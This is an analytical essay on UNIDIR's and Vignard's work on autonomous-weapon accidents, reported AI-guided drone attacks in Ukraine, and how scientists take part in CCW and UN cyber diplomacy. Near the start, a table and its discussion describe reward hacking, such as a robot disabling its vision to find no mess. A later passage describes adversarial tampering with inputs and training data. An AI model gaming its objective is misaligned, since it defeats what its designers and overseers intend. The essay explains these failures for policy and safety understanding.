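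UNIDIR's final observation was that designers build their own values and biases into a system, for instance when they decide how much risk is acceptable or how much testing is enough. To show how hard it is to translate what people want into a machine's goals, UNIDIR reprinted a list from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five ways a machine-learning system might cause accidents. UNIDIR argued that the list applied to weapons, but gave weapon examples for only two of the five problems. In the table, the ambulance is UNIDIR's example and the other weapon examples are added illustrations.

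| Problem | Cleaning robot | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route | Cuts a city's water main to hit a truck, because its goal mentions only trucks |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it finds no mess | Shoots at wrecks in training, because every hit scores |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask people about every object it might throw away | Gets a lawyer's opinion on only a few of its thousands of practice attacks |
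| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Tries out a new route through civilian air traffic |
| Distributional shift | Uses methods from a factory floor in an office | Learns to attack any unidentified moving vehicle, then meets an ambulance |

UNIDIR illustrated reward hacking with a system that is supposed to recognise tanks but learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather happened to differ between the training pictures with tanks and those without. UNIDIR noted that the story may be apocryphal. It is also not an example of reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues used the term, which was for cases where the designer specified the wrong objective, so that the system would misbehave even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The tank system had the right objective, to label tanks correctly, and would have learned to do so from unlimited pictures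 of tanks in all weathers. The fault was in its training data and shows up when the weather changes, so the example is one of distributional shift. UNIDIR's footnote makes the same connection.

Reward hacking and distributional shift need different fixes. A designer fixes a reward hack by changing the reward. One way to address distributional shift is to reweight the training data. If p₀(x) is the probability of a picture x in training and p*(x) is its probability in use, each training picture gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), so pictures that were rare in training but are common in battle count for more. This method assumes that the correct label for a given picture stays the same, and it becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. If the training data contains no pictures of tanks in sunshine, p₀(x) is zero for such pictures and there is nothing to reweight, so the designers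 have to take new photographs.

Amodei and colleagues also wanted systems to detect when they are performing badly, since machine-learning systems often assign high confidence to wrong answers. A weapon that could do this might hold its fire and signal an operator for help, if it still had a communications link.

### Hacked weapons

Enemies can also cause failures on purpose. In the 2017 paper on cyber operations, Vignard argued that anything that runs on software is open to attack, and cited a 2014 review that found significant weaknesses in nearly all the US weapon systems tested. If a hacked weapon kills its owner's troops, the event fits UNIDIR's definition of an accident from the owner's point of view, even though the hacker intended it.

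Autonomy makes some of these weaknesses worse. A single software flaw may be present in every weapon of a class, and operators may take longer to notice it when they are far from the weapon and rarely in contact with it. The Heartbleed bug went undetected in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years. Vignard asked whether the owner of a weapon that was on a long mission and mostly out of contact could repair such a flaw remotely, recall the weapon or at least shut it down. Using different software in different weapons would limit the damage from any one flaw, but the weapons might not work well together.

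An attacker can interfere with an autonomous weapon without breaking into it. Small changes to a road sign can make a neural network misread it while a person sees nothing odd, and an enemy might disguise targets or tamper with training data in similar ways. Operators could miss the signs of tampering because they get used to surprises from systems that learn. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts found inexplicable but that turned out to be good. An operator who has seen several such successes has less reason to suspect sabotage when a weapon behaves strangely.

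Vignard also warned of a "flash conflict", by analogy with stock-market crashes in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene. Two online booksellers once let programs set their prices in response to each other, and a textbook that normally cost less than $40 reached more than $23 million before someone noticed. Neither program had malfunctioned. Two armies' weapons could escalate in the same way, by chance or because someone deliberately triggered it. The mechanism is real, but weapons, unlike prices, are limited by range and ammunition. The danger is greater for software that advises commanders or launches cyber attacks.

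### The case for testing and review

One reply to UNIDIR is that armed forces test their weapons and can restrict how they use them. Scharre thought the risks of very simple autonomous weapons might be manageable if operators used them only in limited, controlled settings. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Vignard objected that a weapon that keeps learning after deployment may no longer be the weapon the lawyers reviewed. States could meet that objection by freezing the software and reviewing each update as a new weapon, though this would take time and make the weapon less adaptable.

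In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argued that both schools of accident theory overlook how armed forces buy and develop software. If a system's users can comment only during final tests, their feedback comes too late to change the basic design, and accidents become more likely. One of his cases is a Patriot air-defence system that failed to intercept a Scud missile in the 1991 Gulf War. A small timing error in its software grew the longer the system ran, and crews ran their systems for longer than the designers had expected. On this view, ordinary measures such as listening to crews earlier could prevent many accidents.

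UNIDIR also did not compare autonomous weapons with soldiers, who kill civilians and their own side by mistake and sometimes commit atrocities deliberately. A weapon that has accidents could still be an improvement. But average error rates don't show whether copies of a weapon can all fail at once. If 1,000 soldiers each made a grave error once in 1,000 days, independently of one another, there would be about one error a day. If 1,000 identical weapons failed only once in 10,000 days, but all on the same day, they would average a tenth as many errors, with all 1,000 coming in a single day about every 27 years. Scharre called this kind of event "mass fratricide" when the victims are friendly forces. A government might reasonably prefer the soldiers' record, especially if a thousand simultaneous errors could start a war.

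### UNIDIR's policy options

UNIDIR laid out three options. States could ban autonomous weapons as a precaution, or suspend their introduction until they had agreed on how to prevent accidents and verify compliance. Anyone who wanted to deploy such a weapon would then have to show that it was safe. UNIDIR thought the prospects for this dim. A less drastic option was to adopt technical standards for testing, risk assessment, training and fail-safe devices, though UNIDIR suspected that reliable fail-safes might be a "pipe dream". The most modest option was to add accidents to the Geneva talks, which might solve nothing but would at least make officials aware of the problem.

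In 2019 the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment, but the principle does not specify how much risk is too much. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a method from climate policy, which considers the hazard itself, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures could reduce the harm. They pointed out that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons needs a threshold, and that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it can do hardly any damage. They wanted the threshold set by a forum that includes everyone affected, but acknowledged that it is hard to say who belongs to such a community internationally. The people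 most exposed to these weapons are often not citizens of the state that uses them.

### Reported attacks in Ukraine

In 2016 UNIDIR wrote that few if any armed forces had deployed weapons that were autonomous in any general way. Reports from the war in Ukraine now describe people dying in attacks by such weapons, though none describes the deaths as accidents.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. His side sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones had no video feed or other link to their operators, and the company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The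 only source for the story is Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes such drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still added "if confirmed" two months later. Ukraine bans drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, but officials and manufacturers have discussed relaxing the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

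If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones did what their operators wanted, so this was neither a failure nor an accident in UNIDIR's sense. Using them this way was still dangerous, because if a drone had gone after a villager or a Ukrainian patrol, nobody could have seen this happening or called the drone back.

There is more detailed evidence about an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Russian operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular gas station and pick its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones in these attacks were autonomous because they had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. They also found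 terrain images for navigation, and code showing which kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals.

This is fairly strong evidence of autonomy, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones, not in the one that killed the three people, and Russia has not acknowledged the attack, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

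The collision with the wall looks like a failure under UNIDIR's definition, since the drone did not reach its target. It is less clear whether the deaths were unintended, because the operators had sent explosives to a gas station in a city, where anyone would expect civilians. The crash is also weak evidence of how well the drone could recognise propane tanks, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall.

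Kramer also reported an argument for such weapons, that they can examine a target before striking, whereas an artillery shell falls on whatever is there. That might save lives if the operators want to spare civilians. Ukrainian air-defence officials told him that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at gas stations as well as military recruitment centres. Greater accuracy would not protect civilians at a gas station if the gas station was the target.

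## How technical experts take part in diplomacy on AI and cyber security

UNIDIR's papers gave diplomats technical knowledge secondhand, but Vignard also wanted scientists to attend the talks themselves. In *Manifestos and open letters*, an essay of 26 April for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Vignard (2018) argued that researchers worried about autonomous weapons needed to do more than issue public warnings. She signed the essay and noted that it did not represent UNIDIR's views, so it is better evidence of her own views than the institute's unsigned papers.

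### The argument of the essay

Every delegation at the CCW talks had some expertise in arms control, Vignard wrote, but only a few included anyone trained in AI or robotics. Most therefore lacked the people who best understood the field's unsolved problems. She wrote that researchers often could not explain how a system arrived at its output, and that systems picked up biases from their training data, failed in surroundings nobody had anticipated, and could be fooled by inputs an adversary had specially crafted. Civilian AI has the same problems, but she thought they were particularly acute in weapons.

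The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) prompted Vignard's essay. Founders and heads of AI and robotics companies had signed the letter the previous August, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They urged states to prevent an arms race before "this Pandora's box" opened. Vignard took the concern seriously, but feared that governments would dismiss warnings from afar as advocacy and that scientists would then lose the chance to contribute what only they knew. She thought legal scholars had done better, because they had identified the specific questions autonomy raises for humanitarian and human rights law.

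The chair invited a considerable number of scientists to address the 2017 CCW meeting, but few others came. Vignard suggested that scientists register as observers, which the CCW allows more readily than most arms control bodies do. Observers can often speak and hold side events. She also suggested that governments add outside scientists to their delegations and encourage more of them to attend. She expected these steps to make the discussion more rigorous and narrow the gap in understanding.

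### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Vignard compared the letter's signatories with the scientists behind the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which warned that nuclear war could end humanity. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat were its main organizers. According to Pugwash's *Revisiting the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (2014), Rotblat had worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would build one. Ten of the manifesto's eleven signatories won a Nobel Prize at some point.

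The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately with people with government and military experience. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995. Vignard noted that many people think the manifesto itself had a limited effect on disarmament, and she wanted the scientists of 2018 to move sooner from warnings to regular contact with policymakers.

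The history can also support the opposite conclusion, because Pugwash might not have existed without a famous public statement. A letter can therefore be the first step towards the engagement Vignard wanted. Pugwash also differed from what she proposed, in that its members mostly talked in private, outside any negotiation, while an observer at the CCW speaks in front of official delegations.

The talks on banning nuclear tests, which Vignard had watched as a student, are a closer precedent. From 1976 an official group of scientists in Geneva worked out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect underground explosions, and ran large trials. When diplomats negotiated the test ban treaty in the 1990s, they had a tested design to build on. But the seismologists needed to find out how small an explosion the network could detect, which they could measure. Engineers can likewise measure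 how often a weapon mistakes an ambulance for a truck, but much of the CCW debate is about how many such mistakes are acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that.

### Were the open letters only warnings?

The signatories of the 2017 letter welcomed the new expert group on autonomous weapons, praised the choice of chair, and wrote that many of their researchers and engineers were "eager to offer technical advice". Vignard quoted the letter's warnings but did not mention this offer. Some signatories had already been to Geneva, including Russell, who addressed the delegates as an invited expert in April 2015. Vignard acknowledged that prominent researchers from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had spoken there and organised events.

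Those researchers show a weakness in her argument, which tends to treat distance and advocacy as one problem. A scientist could fly to Geneva and still be an advocate demanding a ban, while a group of engineers could send delegates a purely technical report from home. Attending in person helps because delegates can ask questions and the scientist has to answer them, but it also costs far more than adding a signature. Vignard did not discuss who would pay for a researcher's weeks in Geneva. Without funding, the observers are likely to come from campaigns or from companies with products to sell.

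Letters may also put a subject on the agenda even when they add little knowledge, though the evidence for this is mixed. Scientists had published an earlier appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), at an AI conference in Buenos Aires that July, and it has since collected more than 34,000 signatures. The CCW had already met twice on the subject by then, and it had created the expert group before the 2017 letter, so neither letter started the talks. They probably did more to publicize the subject outside Geneva. Vignard called the 2017 letter significant and used it to open an essay on how scientists should take part.

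### Critics of the 2015 letter

The signatories of the 2015 open letter wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". AI researchers know a good deal about feasibility but have no special knowledge of black markets or arms races, so Vignard's worry about advocacy applies more strongly to those subjects.

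Some specialists thought the letter was wrong about the technology as well. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, shared the signatories' unease but found insufficient scientific support for their conclusion. They pointed out that the letter shortened the Pentagon's definition, leaving out the words "once activated" and the explicit mention of human-supervised weapons. Like UNIDIR, they preferred to ask which functions of a weapon a computer performs.

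Their main objection concerned recognition. Existing software could match a radar or a tank to a stored signature, but could not tell whether civilians were nearby. They argued that if people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs, a machine cannot learn to do so from the same photographs. They expected such problems to delay the weapons the signatories feared, "perhaps indefinitely". They also thought the letter's example of armed quadcopters hunting for people was better suited to the tabloid press.

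That forecast now looks wrong. If the Ukrainian manufacturer's account of the test near Bakhmut is true, quadcopters killed two soldiers without human control nine years after the letter. The critics had assumed that such a weapon would have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian. Lawful use requires that ability in most places, but an army can send out drones that lack it. Still, Ganascia and his co-authors were right to ask which criteria a machine would apply. They observed that a rule such as "target is moving" requires no AI. Drones programmed to destroy everything they meet are not much more sophisticated. The 2015 letter did not distinguish these crude weapons from ones that can pick out a particular group of people, though the two call for different rules.

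The dispute also complicates Vignard's proposal. She conceded that scientists disagreed about the hazards and that the worried ones had been the most vocal. A government that chooses the scientists on its delegation can bring a sceptic if it opposes new rules, or a signatory if it wants a ban. Either side can also cite unsolved problems as a reason to forbid the weapons or to wait for more research.

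By the mid-2020s, people from both sides of this dispute were advising on the same project. Russell and Toby Walsh, the contact person for both letters, were members of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (2025). Catherine Tessier, one of the 2015 letter's critics, was among its expert advisers, according to a list from HCSS (2024), the think tank in The Hague that published the commission's report. IEEE SA, the standards body of the engineering society IEEE, produced a framework that sets out which technical matters people must consider at each stage of a military system's life to meet legal requirements. *Expert Network on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published by UNIDIR, describes the institute's fellowship that teaches women diplomats about AI. This work is close to what Vignard asked for, but it takes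 place alongside the negotiations and does not change the delegations themselves.

### The UN's cyber expert groups

Vignard had seen from the inside another way of bringing expertise into diplomacy, the UN expert group. Since 2004 the UN had run a series of these groups on information and communications technologies in international security, or cyber security for short. Russia had sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998, when many states were not yet convinced that it mattered.

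A cyber expert group begins with a mandate from the General Assembly. The UN selects the member states, each state names an expert, and the experts meet for a few weeks in total over a year or two. They have to agree on the whole text of their report. The group then sends the report to the Assembly and dissolves. The report is not binding, but the Assembly can call on all states to be guided by it, as it did without a vote in 2015 for that year's report.

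Such a group has no permanent secretariat. At a UNIDIR conference in New York in October 2017, Vignard said that the only people in the room when a group met, besides the national experts and people associated with them, were a secretary from the UN's disarmament office and a small team of consultants (Mueller, 2017, *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security*). UNIDIR had provided consultants to every group except the first. James Lewis, who moderated her panel, introduced Vignard as a consultant to all but one of the five groups up to then, so she probably served in the four from 2009 to 2017.

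The consultants' main advantage was their memory of earlier negotiations. Membership changed from one group to the next, and some newcomers wanted to reopen points that earlier groups had settled. A consultant who had been present for those talks knew how the wording had come about. Lewis, who had also worked with three of the groups, gave the example of helping poorer countries with their cyber defences. This entered the 2010 report because a single state insisted on it, and every later report gave it a full section. Vignard advised readers to look for what a report leaves out. The 2015 group, for example, only took "note" of the principles of humanitarian law, because its members could not agree to say that those principles apply in cyberspace.

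The groups kept no public records, so outsiders cannot trace any sentence to UNIDIR's consultants. Vignard said the secrecy had also let several errors about the groups become accepted as fact.

| Years | UN body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 | No agreement |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 | A brief report |
| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 | International law applies to states' use of these technologies |
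| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 | 11 voluntary norms for states |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 | No agreement |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | 25 | Agreed report |
| 2019–21 | Open-ended working group | All UN members | Agreed report |
| 2021–25 | Open-ended working group | All UN members | Agreement on a permanent body |

### What replaced the expert groups

In 2017 Vignard thought the cyber expert groups could not go on indefinitely. On other subjects, such groups prepare for a wider negotiation, but the cyber groups had become the negotiation, and fewer than a quarter of the UN's members had ever taken part. The General Assembly responded in 2018 by creating two bodies, another closed group and an open-ended working group for all states. Vignard opened UNIDIR's conference on them in June 2019. Hinck and Demidov (2019) reported that speakers there expected technical experts to add "necessary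 realism", and that the open-ended group would hold the first consultations with companies in a UN process on cyber security.

After the talks were opened to every state, states could still keep experts out. In 2022 Russia and Ukraine vetoed around a third of the non-state organisations that had applied to attend a meeting of the next working group, according to Global Partners Digital (2022), a digital rights organisation. The organisations Russia vetoed included incident responders, who deal with cyber attacks as they happen.

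That working group ended in 2025, and a permanent body called the Global Mechanism follows it. Non-governmental organisations that already have formal status with the UN's Economic and Social Council can gain accreditation to its main sessions. Everyone else can attend only if no state objects, as Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* explained. A single objection could therefore still exclude a university laboratory or a security company. By comparison, the CCW is welcoming, as Vignard said.

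### How far the cyber experience applies to military AI

The cyber groups show that rival powers can build up agreed text over several rounds, even after failures, but that agreement tends to stop when states have to say how international law applies. The 2013 group affirmed that the law applies, much as the CCW's expert group did for autonomous weapons in 2017. The 2017 cyber group failed with states still divided over self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law, and the CCW has spent nine years on similar questions.

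Agreement on norms is also poor evidence that states have changed their behaviour. One of the 11 norms agreed in 2015 is that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia belonged to the group that wrote the norms. States could also disregard a voluntary text on autonomous weapons, which is one reason many of them want binding rules.

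The two subjects differ in other respects. ICT4Peace's *Can arms control and disarmament contribute to a secure cyberspace* cautioned that arms control experience does not transfer directly to cyberspace, where a military build-up creates no objects to count. Experience with cyber norms does not transfer directly to autonomous weapons either. Diplomats could write cyber norms about conduct, such as leaving power grids alone, without defining a cyber weapon, but a ban on certain autonomous weapons has to state which weapons it covers. Inspectors could count drones, but the software that makes a drone autonomous is as hard to see as any cyber tool.

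Companies matter in both fields. At the 2017 conference Vignard said that the private sector was in many ways ahead of states in proposing norms for new technologies, and pointed to Microsoft's idea of a "Digital Geneva Convention". She added that governments still treated international security as a matter for them alone, though they could not manage cyber threats without industry. UNIDIR has since taken a similar view of military AI. It brought diplomats together with companies and research laboratories at a 2025 conference, described in UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series* (2026), and in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) it looked ahead to "structured engagement with industry". Companies know their systems better than the other participants do, but they also sell them, so diplomats would need independent scientists to check the companies' claims.

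Even good technical advice has limited influence under a consensus rule. Better understanding can help a government see what it is giving up, but it cannot stop one that wants to keep its freedom of action. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats cut the words "predictable and reliable" from the CCW text, removing a requirement that engineers had a great deal to say about, even though scientists had been able to attend the talks for years.

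### Vignard at Johns Hopkins

Since October 2021 Vignard has been a senior analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. According to the directory The Org, she works there on international norms for the ethical, legal and social aspects of new military technologies. The Org also lists her as a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR and as a research scholar in science diplomacy and technology policy at the university's Institute for Assured Autonomy. The laboratory and the university's engineering school run the institute together to make autonomous systems safe and reliable (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2024, *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*). Since the move, little of what Vignard has written or said about governing AI has been made public.
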